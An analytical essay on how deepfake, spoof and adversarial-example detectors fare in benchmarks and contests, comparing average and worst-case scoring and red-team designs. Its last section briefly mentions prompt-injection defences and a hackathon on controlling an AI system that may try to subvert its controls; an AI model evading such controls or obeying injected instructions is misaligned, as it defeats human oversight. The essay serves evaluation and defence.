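*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from material that people suspected was fake in 2024. Much of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit with a free detection service that was open first to journalists and fact-checkers and later to the public. The rest came from posts that X users had flagged. The test contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items by tracing their sources and looking for signs of AI, and they left out anything they could not classify.

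The researchers ran nine open detectors on this material, three for each medium, and compared the results with the same detectors' scores on the test data from their original papers. The averages are:

| Medium | AUC on original test data | AUC on 2024 material | Best single detector on 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

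The paper's summary reports relative falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but the published scores imply a fall of about 41% for video. The percentages also understate the loss, because guessing already earns an AUC of 0.5. A detector whose AUC halves from 1 to 0.5 can no longer tell real from fake at all. The audio detectors lost 97% of their lead over guessing, the image detectors 92% and the video detectors 89%.

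The test items are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic. People tended to send in items they could not judge by eye, so both the genuine items and the fakes were difficult. The results are therefore more useful to a fact-checker than to a platform that scans every upload.

Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from seven suppliers, and the best reached an AUC of 0.79 on video, 0.90 on images and 0.93 on audio. The audio figure is somewhat inflated because commercial detectors were used to decide some of the labels they were scored against. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if they heard signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

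No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, the researchers' estimated lower bound for the accuracy of human analysts. They based that estimate on how often two labellers agreed, but people with the same training can make the same mistake.

The researchers retrained the open detectors on 60% of the material and tested them on the other 40%. One audio detector's AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91, and the best video detector's rose from 0.63 to 0.82. Only one of the three image detectors improved much, from 0.53 to 0.73. For audio at least, the designs were adequate, and most of the gap came from training data that did not resemble what people were sharing. But the test material came from the same year and the same kinds of users as the training material, so we can't tell from this result how long the improvement would last.

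Some weaknesses remained after retraining. Accuracy was about 17% lower on videos that mixed real and altered faces, and about 35% lower when the forger had altered something other than a face. Adding background music, which anyone can do without knowing how a detector works, cut the accuracy of the audio detectors by about 18%, mostly because they missed more fakes.

### Political deepfakes

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues collected 232 images and 173 videos posted between 2018 and September 2025, mostly about American politics. News organisations or fact-checkers had already established whether each was real.

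The researchers tested twelve academic detectors, all trained on the same recent collection of AI-made faces, and three detectors from Semantic Forensics, a DARPA programme. They also tried commercial tools and ten general-purpose AI models that can look at pictures. The best score in each group was:

| Group | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Academic detectors | 0.75 | 0.74 |
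| DARPA programme | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Commercial tools | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| General-purpose models | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Commercial detectors vary widely, so the best score is a poor guide to the group. The nine commercial image detectors scored from 0.39 to 0.96, so a buyer who knew only that commercial tools do well could have bought one that was worse than guessing.

Lin and colleagues point out that the DARPA detectors in the second row targeted particular kinds of fake under controlled conditions, and may not have been updated since the programme ended. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from their scores that DARPA wasted its money. The scores support paying for upkeep more than they support choosing different winners.

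The general-purpose models' scores may be inflated. Every item in the test had already appeared in a fact-check or news report, and the paid models can look things up online. GPT-5, which scored best, might therefore have recognised some well-known fakes instead of detecting them, and recognising known fakes wouldn't help a journalist check one that appeared an hour ago. The models also date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

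The test contained very few genuine images. One general-purpose model seems to have called every image fake and was right about 86.2% of them, which implies that about 200 of the 232 were fake and only 32 were genuine. With so few genuine images, chance alone could easily move an AUC of 0.75 by 0.08 in either direction. The gap between 0.75 and 0.96 is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking among the academic detectors means little.

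### Imitations of real use

For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) ran a much larger test, with more than 500,000 fake images. Despite the title, these fakes had never circulated. The researchers, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, made them by swapping faces in three public photo collections with SimSwap and Inswapper, two programs that fraudsters can easily get.

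Six open detectors had AUCs from 0.52 to 0.96 on SimSwap fakes and from 0.54 to 0.80 on Inswapper fakes. SBI, the strongest detector on SimSwap fakes, dropped to 0.76 on Inswapper fakes.

Changing the photographs affected the score even more than changing the program. A detector called MAT scored 0.99 on SimSwap fakes made from one collection of everyday faces and 0.49 on those made from celebrity portraits. A team that demonstrated MAT only on the everyday faces could have honestly reported a nearly perfect result.

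Pirogov and Artemev then shrank the fakes to 128 pixels, and SBI's AUC on the SimSwap images dropped from 0.96 to 0.39. The test may exaggerate the drop, because the researchers seem to have shrunk and compressed only the fakes. This would help a detector that tends to score low-quality images as fake and hurt one that tends to score sharp images as fake. MAT's score rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when they compressed the fakes. A fairer test would degrade the genuine photos as well.

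When Lin and colleagues blurred, compressed and rotated their political items, most detectors' AUCs stayed within about 10% of their original values. The researchers suggest that social media had already compressed the files, so further damage had little effect. Detectors can therefore seem more stable on degraded pictures than on clean laboratory ones because their accuracy on degraded pictures is already lower.

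Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, combined the two approaches. Their dataset, DeepFake-MIX, has more than 50,000 clips. They made many of the fakes using 26 methods and took others from older datasets. They also collected clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, and only these clips show how detectors perform on material in circulation.

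All eight detectors did worse on the collected clips than on their usual benchmarks. LAA-Net's accuracy, for example, fell from 99% to 69%. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on where the cut-off is set, so part of the fall could come from a badly placed cut-off, which a detector's owner can adjust.

The study is most useful on ordinary additions to video, such as watermarks and subtitles. A detector called NPR, trained on a standard set of celebrity deepfakes, was right 91% of the time on clean test clips, 61% when the researchers added a watermark and 47% when they added subtitles. People add subtitles to videos for innocent reasons. Including such additions in the training data raised accuracy on the collected clips by about 5%, and training on the whole new dataset raised it further. This agrees with what Chandra and colleagues found when they retrained detectors.

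### Good scores for flagging everything

A detector that labels every item "fake" is useless, but it scores well on several common measures if most of the test items are fake. Lin and colleagues used such a program as a baseline. It was more accurate than all three commercial tools on the videos. On images and videos together, it matched or beat all ten general-purpose models and all but one of the fifteen academic and DARPA detectors.

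The study by Chandra and colleagues produced a similar result by accident when one image detector, after retraining, labeled everything fake. It still had the highest F1 score of the three, 0.77, though its AUC was 0.56. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are fake with the share of fakes caught, so it doesn't reward a detector for correctly identifying genuine images.

To avoid this trap, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, used the Matthews correlation coefficient as their main measure. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that labels every image fake. They ranked 36 detectors on 100 hand-picked difficult images, 79 of them fake. Commercial services had the best typical score, followed by general-purpose models and then open detectors. Some detectors with a high AUC did poorly at the cut-off supplied by their makers, so a buyer who used them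 as delivered would have got worse performance than the AUC suggested. With only 21 genuine images, however, each false alarm raises a detector's false positive rate by almost five percentage points.

Fairness scores can mislead in the same way. The 2025 NeurIPS deepfake contest covered fairness between groups of people as well as detection. Suppose organisers measure fairness as the gap between two groups' false positive rates. Detector P wrongly flags 4% of genuine photos of one group and 8% of the other, a gap of four percentage points. Detector Q wrongly flags 50% for each group, so it has no gap. Q gets a perfect fairness score, although both groups would be far better off with P.

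An organiser could avoid this by scoring detectors on the error rate of their worst-off group, which is 8% for P and 50% for Q, or by requiring a minimum AUC before fairness counts. The problem could arise with real detectors. Three of the academic detectors that Lin and colleagues tested were designed to be fair, and one of those had an AUC of 0.53 on images, which means it could barely tell real faces from fake ones for any group, even if it treated every group alike.

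AI-text detectors need a sensible cut-off even more, because a false alarm at a school harms a particular pupil. A teacher cannot use an AUC, even one as high as the runner-up's in Kaggle's essay contest, to decide which score justifies an accusation, and a cut-off that works on one set of essays may fail on another.

### The NTIRE contests of 2026

The organisers of the two NTIRE contests tried to build some of these difficulties into the test. In the smaller contest, on altered faces, Hopf and colleagues gave teams only 1,000 training images, mainly to show the damage to expect, and let them add any public data. The public and private tests had 1,000 images each, half of them fake. The damage included noise, blur, compression and odder effects, such as a faint enlarged copy of the picture laid over itself. After the 24-hour public test, ShallowReal won with an AUC of 0.917 on the private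 test.

All the faces in that contest came from a single collection of celebrity videos. The private test added more fakes and more image damage but no new source of genuine pictures, and MAT's results show how much that can matter.

The other contest covered AI-generated images of any subject. Gushchin and colleagues assembled 108,750 genuine images and 185,750 fakes from 42 generators. They applied one to five random kinds of damage to half of the test images, both genuine and fake. The main score was the AUC on the damaged half, and they reported the AUC on clean images separately. The winning team, MICV, averaged 0.972 on damaged images and 0.997 on clean ones. Ant International finished 0.0002 behind on the main score.

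ShallowReal would have come third on clean images alone, with an AUC of 0.995. On damaged images its AUC was 0.834, and it finished ninth. This is good evidence for the reformers' view that the choice of test can change who wins.

It is also surprising, because ShallowReal had won the contest on damaged faces with almost the same design. Five teams appear in both published rankings:

| Team | Place, altered faces | Place, AI-generated images |
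|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 1 | 9 |
| INTSIG | 2 | 4 |
| Ant International | 3 | 2 |
| Reagvis Labs | 6 | 7 |
| PSU | 11 | 8 |

The order is nearly the same in both contests if ShallowReal is excluded, as Hardt would expect, but there is almost no relationship once it is included. Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the tasks differ, since one contest dealt with swapped or re-animated faces and the other with wholly generated pictures. But a newsroom does not know in advance which kind of fake it will receive. If it had chosen the winner of the first contest as its detector, it would have done badly on the material of the second.

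### Why old detectors scored 0.42 on NTIRE images

von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, ran eleven published detectors, and their own variant of one of them, on 10,000 images from the NTIRE contest on AI-generated images. Their AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.62, and five did worse than guessing. Next to the winner's 0.97, this looks like proof that the contest produced an enormous improvement.

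However, the two results come from different images. Von Stryk and Keuper drew their sample from a portion of the NTIRE data that contains 17,982 genuine pictures. Gushchin and colleagues had only about 9,000 genuine pictures in all their validation and test sets combined, and 100,000 in the training set, so the sample must have come from the training set. The share of genuine pictures is also the same, 36%, in that portion and in the training set.

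The older detectors look even worse in one respect. The training fakes came from 20 open generators, but the organisers saved most of the strongest generators for the later tests, so the winners scored 0.97 on fakes that should have been harder to detect.

The comparison is also unfair to the older detectors because the winners had prepared for this contest and the others had not. Age is only part of the explanation, since two detectors published in 2025 scored just 0.46 and 0.51. The leading entries were built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model from Meta, but the model alone doesn't explain their lead. When von Stryk and Keuper put DINOv3 into an existing detector that needs no training, its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.62, which made it the best of the twelve but still a weak detector. The teams' added training must account for most of the rest.

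They could have learned three things from it, and these differ in how well they should carry over:

- *The contest's own pictures.* The genuine images in every stage came from the same three web collections. A detector that has learned what those look like may be less sure about a photo from somewhere else.
- *The damage.* Teams practised on blurred, noisy and compressed images. Real pictures suffer in similar ways, so this should help outside the contest, though the mixture will differ.
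- *Current generators.* MICV trained on millions of images, including some from Qwen-Image and from the Nano Banana family, both of which the organisers had reserved for the later stages. A company that sells a detector ought to do exactly this. But it means that the contest tested how well MICV kept up with known generators more than how it would handle one that nobody had seen.

The contest thus rewarded something valuable, which lasts only as long as someone keeps collecting new fakes.

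von Stryk and Keuper also tested for false alarms on 9,115 ordinary smartphone photos. They set each detector's cut-off at the point where it missed fakes as often as it flagged genuine images. When they set it using old-fashioned fakes, a detector called UnivFD wrongly flagged 0.2% of the phone photos. When they set it using the NTIRE images, the same detector wrongly flagged 39.1% of the same photos. The low figure is no comfort, because at that cut-off UnivFD caught almost none of the modern fakes.

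UnivFD did no worse on phone photos than its weak AUC would lead us to expect. With an AUC of only 0.60, a cut-off chosen this way wrongly flags roughly 43% of genuine images even on the data used to set it, assuming that scores for genuine and fake images follow similar bell curves. But two other detectors flagged 89% and 91% of the photos, which is much worse than guessing and suggests a particular problem with phone pictures.

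Keuper had predicted in an earlier co-written paper that phones which process their pictures more heavily would set off more false alarms. In the new data, only two of the twelve detectors behaved as predicted, and four did the opposite. But old iPhones dominate the collection, and only 212 of its 935,399 photos are known to come from phones released in 2021 or later, so the prediction has hardly been tested on the phones people carry now.

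The obvious next step is to run the NTIRE winners on the phone photos and on the material that Chandra and colleagues collected. The organisers could do this, since they have already rerun the leading teams' models to check the scores. If MICV's detector kept an AUC above 0.9 on the 2024 material and raised few false alarms on the photos, it would be worth buying. If its AUC dropped to 0.6, most of what the team had learned would be specific to the contest.

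### How much of the gap contests can explain

Critics of contests could reasonably cite audio detection. The three audio detectors that fell to an average AUC of 0.51 had scored nearly perfectly on data from ASVspoof 2019, a shared task on fake speech. Researchers kept using its test data long after the contest ended, and came to treat a high score on it as the sign of a good detector.

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, examined how informative such a score is. They froze a general-purpose speech model that had not been trained to detect fakes and added the simplest possible classifier on top. At the cut-off where missed fakes and false alarms were equally common, its error rate on the ASVspoof test was 4.8%. Only the best individual system in the shared task had done better, at 4.0%. On a recent video benchmark, the same method reached an AUC of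 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector.

The researchers conclude that these tests largely reward a general understanding of speech or video, not skill in forensics. However, they picked the best layer of each model after seeing the results, which makes the simple classifier look slightly better than it is. A more optimistic reading is that general-purpose models are very good at detecting fakes. The NTIRE winners' reliance on DINOv3 is consistent with that reading.

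Performance also varies widely between generators, which is a more serious problem when forgers can choose their tool. On fake speech from 84 generators, the best simple classifier caught 89% of the fakes on average, but only 39% of those from DeepGram. On the video benchmark, its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 depending on the generator. The invented detector A had the same weakness, since it won on its average but failed once forgers found the kind of fake it missed.

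Even so, the evidence does not show that contests in particular are to blame. The image detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were known for their results on ordinary research datasets, and they lost 92% of their lead over guessing, close to the 97% that the audio detectors lost. Both groups had been measured on fixed tests that had grown old. Such a test can come from a contest or from any popular paper that publishes a dataset.

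Commercial detectors did better than open ones, but after retraining, the best open audio and video detectors came close to them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their choice of training data. If so, a sponsor might get more from paying someone to collect new fakes every month than from looking for a cleverer design.

To separate the effect of contests from the effect of age, researchers would need to compare contest winners with detectors from the same year that never entered a contest, running them all on the same newly collected fakes. They would then need to retrain all the detectors on the same recent data and repeat the test. If the winners were still ahead, the contests would have picked better designs, but if the lead disappeared, the winners had mostly had better data.

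## Whether winning defences survive attackers who adapt

Most of the forgers who fooled detectors in 2025 and 2026 had probably never studied them. A forger who does study a detector has a further advantage, because its makers have to commit to a design before the forger acts.

Suppose a defence is tested against four fixed attacks and stops 95%, 90%, 85% and 30% of the attempts. Its average score is 75%, but attackers who discover that the fourth attack works best will all use it, and the defence will then stop only 30% of attempts. Suppose somebody then designs a fifth attack specifically for this defence, and the defence stops only 5% of those attempts. If the organisers added the fifth attack to their test, the average would still be 61%.

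Adding an attack to a test can raise or lower a defence's average score, but it can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged. The worst score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore an upper limit on how well the defence would do against an attacker who can also look for new ones.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic. Some attacks take skill or money that few people have. A platform that deals mostly with casual forgers may therefore see results close to the average, but a bank cannot count on that.

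### The 2017 contest on altered images

In 2017, the research group Google Brain organised a contest on adversarial images for the NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS. These are images that someone has altered very slightly to make a classifier (a program that names what is in a picture) give the wrong answer. The classifiers are long out of date, but the organisers ran the attacks against all the defences and published both average and worst results, which few others have done.

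*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports 107 defences and 156 attacks in the final round. The attack programs altered 5,000 secret images within a set limit, and a defence earned a point for each altered image it still labelled correctly. Attackers could not see the defences or test images on them. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted after the organisers dropped those that crashed or ran out of time.

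| Final place | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy against worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Each defence's score was an average over 145 attacks, so failing on every image from one attack lowered it by only 0.7 points. TSAIL led by 3 points and could have failed completely against four more attacks and still won. The average included 65 entries from a track where attackers had to force one particular wrong answer, and Kurakin and colleagues found those attacks much weaker than the rest.

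If the contest had ranked defences by their worst result, Rafael Moraes, who placed 24th, would have won. Moraes's defence was 8 points less accurate than TSAIL's on average, but 42 points more accurate when each faced its worst attack. But the organisers calculated the worst results only after the contest, so no team had designed its defence to do well on that measure. Attackers had probably also practised on popular designs, so an unusual defence may have done well partly because nobody was targeting it, and somebody would target it in a second contest.

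### How much an attacker should know

A few months later, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the method behind TSAIL's winning defence, using the team's published code. They reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% while altering the images by no more than the contest's strictest limit. They could also make the classifier give a wrong answer of their choice every time.

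Athalye and Carlini had the code, which the contest's attackers did not have. TSAIL's members had claimed only that their method resisted attackers who were unaware of it, so the 0% under Athalye and Carlini's attack does not contradict the 95.3% in the contest.

Athalye and Carlini reply that resistance to an unaware attacker is of little use, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They add that, in their experience, defences that fail against a fully informed attacker tend to fail against a less informed one too. Part of Carlini's experience came from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which he and David Wagner tested ten published defences and found that none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked.

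The contest's own results are better evidence of whether winning defences last than anyone's experience. One attack cut the accuracy of TSAIL, the winning defence, to 11.8%, even though the rules kept attackers from knowing which defences they faced. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) later followed the contest's procedure with a newer attack, which succeeded 73.0% of the time on average against three leading defences and three baselines, compared with 66.4% for the attack that won the contest. Because that average combines strong and weak defences, it does not show how much further TSAIL's accuracy fell.

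Attackers clearly do better when they know how a defence works. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the researchers who supplied one of the baseline defences published it after the first round, so entrants could attack it with full knowledge. The defence averaged 77.3%, but its worst result was 1.9%.

The objection is right about what the 0% measures, but it doesn't show that the winning defence can withstand attackers who adapt. The objection also assumes that attackers haven't read the defence's code, and contests tend to make that code public. TSAIL released its code, and Facebook required the winner of its deepfake contest to do the same. Researchers who test safeguards on language models have since found similar gaps between the results of fixed and adaptive tests.

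### Fakers and detectors in rounds

Facebook had outside researchers attack the winning detectors from its contest only after the ranking was final. The DeepFake Game Competition, organised mainly by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, included attackers as contestants. *DFGC 2021* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes six one-week phases. Entrants made fake faces in the first, third and fifth weeks and built detectors in the other three, and each week's entries were tested against the other side's entries from the week before.

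| Detection round | Teams ranked | Median AUC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The typical detector's performance fell steadily towards chance. Some of that may be due to weaker teams joining late, but the organisers attributed it to harder fakes. The best detector recovered in the last round, but by then the fakes had stopped changing, and each detection team could adapt to them by submitting up to ten versions a day and checking its score. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that detectors can withstand fakers who keep adapting.

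The organisers chose this order because fakes usually come before detection in the real world. That is true of a new face-swapping program, but not of a forger who can test fakes on a detector already in use. The order also affected the scores for sets of fakes, which combined image quality with evasion. The best score fell from 2.83 to 2.42 when the organisers rescored the fakes against the final detectors.

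The results don't show that playing against live opponents produced sturdier detectors. When the organisers ran the final entries on the test data from Facebook's contest, the best reached an AUC of only 0.68. Detectors' scores in the game and on Facebook's data were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The top two detectors from Facebook's contest did about as badly on the game's fakes, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.70. The comparison puts the 2021 teams at a disadvantage, because the rules limited their training data to one collection of celebrity videos.

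Eight teams reached the final of the 2022 edition, and the three with the best public scores finished seventh, eighth and sixth, apparently because of clips that the contest's fakers had not made. Peng and colleagues had built the private test from two sources: new clips by the fakers, and clips from face-swapping apps and YouTube. On the fakers' clips, the eight teams finished in much the same order as in public, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. On the clips from apps and YouTube, the order nearly reversed, with a correlation of about −0.7. The team walk_at_zoo had the best AUC of the eight on the fakers' clips (0.93) and the worst on the clips from apps and YouTube (0.45).

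The people who made the app and YouTube clips were presumably not trying to beat these detectors. **The teams' ranking changed because of distribution shift, and the contest's own fakers hardly affected it.** The fakers had limited reason to concentrate on evasion, which was worth 10 of their 35 available points. Five graduate students judged realism and picture quality, which were worth the other 25. With only three rounds of fakes, a faker had just two chances to learn from the results and try again.

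### Copied fingers, faces and eyes

LivDet is a family of contests in detecting spoofs, such as a silicone copy of a finger or a mask of someone's face. The fingerprint series began in 2009, and its organisers have gradually made the test less predictable. Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, give the average errors of the three best entries each year:

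| Year | Spoof materials new to entrants | Spoofs accepted | Genuine fingers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| 2015 | Some | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 2017 | All | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | All | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 2021 | All | 27.0% | 1.1% |

The best entries improved from 2013 to 2019 even as the test got harder, which supporters of contests can fairly call a success. But in 2021 the organisers introduced a new way of copying fingerprints, and the share of spoofs accepted rose more than fivefold.

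The new method was only part of the problem, because the best entries also accepted 17.1% of the spoofs made in the old way. Micheletto and colleagues attribute this partly to training data that contained no glue-like materials. The entries had also become more lenient, since they rejected fewer genuine fingers than ever. Even so, the 2019 results would have given a buyer a poor idea of how a detector would handle the next new kind of spoof.

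Unseen materials are a better test than familiar ones, but the test is still static, like the damaged images in the NTIRE contests. The newest fingerprint edition, *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025), went further by adding a track in which the organisers digitally altered images of spoofs to get them past the detectors. The organisers also stopped supplying training data so that teams could not tailor their entries to it.

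Only three teams entered detectors for ordinary scanners. In the main task, these accepted 16%, 27% and 96% of the spoofs. The 96% belongs to Dermalog, a German company that had topped the 2021 contest, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog claims win in LivDet fingerprint biometrics anti-spoofing competition*. That rate probably reflects how the company set up this entry more than its technology, because in the second task Dermalog's detector accepted only 1–3% of conventional spoofs. But it accepted 40–58% of those made by the method introduced in 2021, so it was still vulnerable to that method four years later.

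In the new track, the entry from the company JIIOV got much worse on some materials. On one, the share of spoofs it accepted rose from 31% to 78%. The entry from the Brazilian university UNIFESP held up best and never accepted more than about 6% of the altered spoofs. But it would have been unusable as a product, because the complete system, which also checks whose finger it is, rejected 99.7% of genuine users. The spoof detector alone rejected about 7% of them, so other parts of the system caused most of the rejections.

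The organisers prepared these attacks without knowing how the entries worked internally, and Orrù and colleagues call them "relatively naive". UNIFESP's good result therefore covers only one general-purpose attack, and an attacker who had studied the entry might do better. The University of Cagliari, which helps run the series, says that LivDet is not an official certificate of quality.

The 2024 face contest shows that the winner can depend on whether organisers score the average or the worst case. *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) ranked entries by the mean of two figures, the share of spoofs accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected. In the still-image category, an anonymous team won with 4.93%, ahead of a company's entry, IDLiveFace, with 5.53%. But the winner accepted 35% of one kind of spoof, a face projected onto a flat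 surface, while the runner-up accepted no more than 2.4% of any kind.

If an attacker uses whichever spoof works best, the mean of the two error rates (accepting spoofs and rejecting genuine faces) becomes 18.2% for the winner and 6.5% for the runner-up. The runner-up was more cautious and rejected 10.6% of genuine faces, compared with 1.3% for the winner. A shop might reasonably prefer the winner, though a bank probably would not. The organisers had kept two kinds of spoof secret, but the winner accepted under 4% of each, so unfamiliar spoofs were not its main weakness.

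The iris contests went through a similar cycle. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) reports that the lowest share of spoofs accepted fell from 9.98% in 2013 to 5.48% in 2015. Biometric Update's *Competition results show iris biometric liveness detection a work in progress* reports that detection got worse in 2020, when the organisers made the test much harder.

By 2025, Dermalog's entry was 99.99% accurate on modern patterned contact lenses, a spoof that had once been notoriously hard to detect. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) reports that the organisers also had laboratory staff try to fool complete systems in person that year. Dermalog was the only company to submit a system for this part. A contest against live attackers cannot rank systems if only one vendor enters, and vendors have a reason not to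 enter because a poor result could hurt sales.

### Paying people to attack

In most of these contests, the attackers were rival entrants or the organisers. The UK and US governments instead hired attackers for their privacy prizes of 2022–2023. The prizes were for federated learning, in which several organisations train one AI model together without pooling their data. The risk is that someone will work out private details from what the organisations exchange or from the finished model.

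NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* says that judges picked 12 of 76 proposals in the first phase. Teams submitted working code in the second phase, and in the third, independent red teams attacked the leading solutions to try to recover the private data. The White House (2023) announced that resilience to these attacks "determined the final winners". That slightly overstates the role of resilience, since a winner's press release on Silicon UK also lists accuracy, efficiency, explainability and innovation among the criteria.

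Of the designs here, this one best tests whether defences survive attackers who adapt. The red teams had specific systems to attack and a reward for breaking them, and the defenders knew from the start that they would be attacked. If the critics are right that teams build for the judges, the defenders had good reason to build for privacy.

The weak point of the UK-US privacy challenge was probably the attackers' budget. The red teams' prizes came to $225,000, according to SoS-VO's *Winners Announced in First Phase of UK-US Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*, or about 14% of the $1.6 million pool. On the British side, DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* lists £40,000 in prizes and 13 participants, an average of about £3,000 each. Applications closed in late November 2022 and the governments announced the winners at the end of March, so the attackers had four months at most.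 A criminal who wanted a bank's customer records could spend longer on an attack and expect to earn more.

The red teams also attacked only the top-scoring solutions from the second phase. This saved money, but they might never have attacked a solution with excellent privacy and mediocre accuracy. The results also can't show whether the winners were harder to break than the losers, a comparison that critics and defenders both need. Comparing the finalists' places before and after the third phase would show whether the attacks changed the ranking.

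Contests with attackers have so far been better at exposing weak defences than at confirming strong ones, and none provides much evidence that the surviving defences stay robust. TSAIL's defence beat 106 others, but people who had its code broke it within months. The detectors from the 2021 deepfake game did poorly on Facebook's material, though that tested them on unfamiliar fakes rather than against determined opponents. Neither case includes a fair comparison with defences from static contests that faced the same attackers with the same budget.

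For a modest sum, a sponsor could learn more by reserving part of the red-team money for anyone who breaks an entry in the year after the prizes are awarded. It could give attackers the code and include some losing entries. The date each entry was first broken would then be a result that no team could secure by preparing for a single deadline.

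## What hackathons reward and what remains afterwards

Few hackathon organisers have anyone attack the entries before awarding prizes. Apart Research usually asks its judges to score how far a project advances its topic, how much it would contribute to AI safety, and whether the work is sound and reproducible, so a team can get full marks without anyone trying to break what it built.

At an Apart hackathon on the security of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), the judges had to consider whether each project would make the world safer if it were fully realised. That is a sensible question about an idea, but a filter against malicious instructions can score well on it even if the prototype stops hardly any of them. The judges also had to check the code and ask whether the results would hold beyond the cases in the submission, so a careful judge could mark down a filter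 that its team had tried on only five examples.

The winner can then depend on how the marks are combined. Suppose each criterion is worth up to five points and the marks are added. One team has a bold but barely tested idea for a filter, and gets 5 for advancing the topic, 5 for safety impact and 2 for quality. Another has a modest filter that withstood an afternoon of determined attacks, and gets 3, 3 and 5. The first team wins by 12 points to 11. An organiser who prefers the tested filter could set a minimum mark for quality, much as Hawaii's hackathon does with its technical score.

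At the London hackathon for potential founders, commercial promise counted as well as safety. *Hacking away at p(doom)*, by Prince and Josh, lists three prizewinners. Crux rewrites C and C++ code in Rust, a programming language that rules out many common security flaws. Socrates searches AI models for dangerous behaviour. SecureMCP defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads. The judges' preference for working code makes it harder to win with a slick presentation, but a prompt-injection defence that has run only on its makers' own examples has not yet been tested against an attacker.

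Some hackathons leave judges too little time to try seriously to break the entries, whatever the judging criteria. BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025) invited more than 70 people to spend a weekend in London building defences against AI threats. The deadline was 5 pm on Sunday and the organisers planned to announce the winners at 7 pm, which is hardly enough time for a red team to read the code.

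Organisers can reward more than a good presentation. Horizon Omega's *AI Control Hackathon 2026 retrospective* (2026) describes a week-long event on getting useful work from an AI system that may be trying to subvert its controls. The event's eight teams worked on defence, attack or the test environment. This is the right structure, but eight teams across three roles can produce only a few contests between attackers and defenders. A student hackathon in Melbourne awarded points for resilience under load and for handling attacks, according to CISSA's *Catalyst Ingenium 2026* (2026). The Human Rights Foundation judged tools for human rights defenders partly on whether people outside the team had adopted them, which is hard to achieve with a good talk alone.

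### What three people can build in 36 hours

Halmans and colleagues report averages of three people per team and 36 hours per hackathon, which gives a team at most 108 hours of work. If each person sleeps for 12 hours and spends six more on meals, talks and the presentation, 54 hours remain, or about a week and a half of one person's working time.

These averages are estimates. After checking 30 projects by hand, Halmans and colleagues treated the first burst of saved changes in each project as the work done at the event. They counted only people who saved code during that burst, so they would miss a teammate who worked only on the slides.

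Some events leave much less time. The London hackathon ran for more than 12 hours, but the agenda in Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon* set aside less than 11 for building as well as lunch, dinner, judging and final presentations.

Hackathon teams often use tools they do not know well. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, studied 592 projects from 73 hackathons in April and May 2018. On average, a team member claimed skill in only about a quarter of the technologies their project used. Unfamiliar tools are fine if people come to learn, but they are a poor start for a security product.

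Hackathon teams borrow most of their code. In *One-off events?*, Imam Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022) traced the code in 22,183 projects listed on Devpost, a site where hackathon teams publish their entries. Only about 9% of the code files dated from the event. About 86% were older, mostly parts of ready-made software packages, and teams added the other 5% later. Borrowing saves time, and a popular package may well be safer than code written by a tired team. But a team without time to examine the package cannot know how its tool would behave under attack.

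Working with data takes even longer. *The Journey of CodeLab* (2025) reports that teams at two early university data science hackathons mostly produced simple analyses, because they had no time to explore the data and apply machine learning. The organisers moved to a longer format. Building a deepfake detector in a weekend presents the same problem, since the studies of existing detectors found that fresh and varied training data mattered a great deal.

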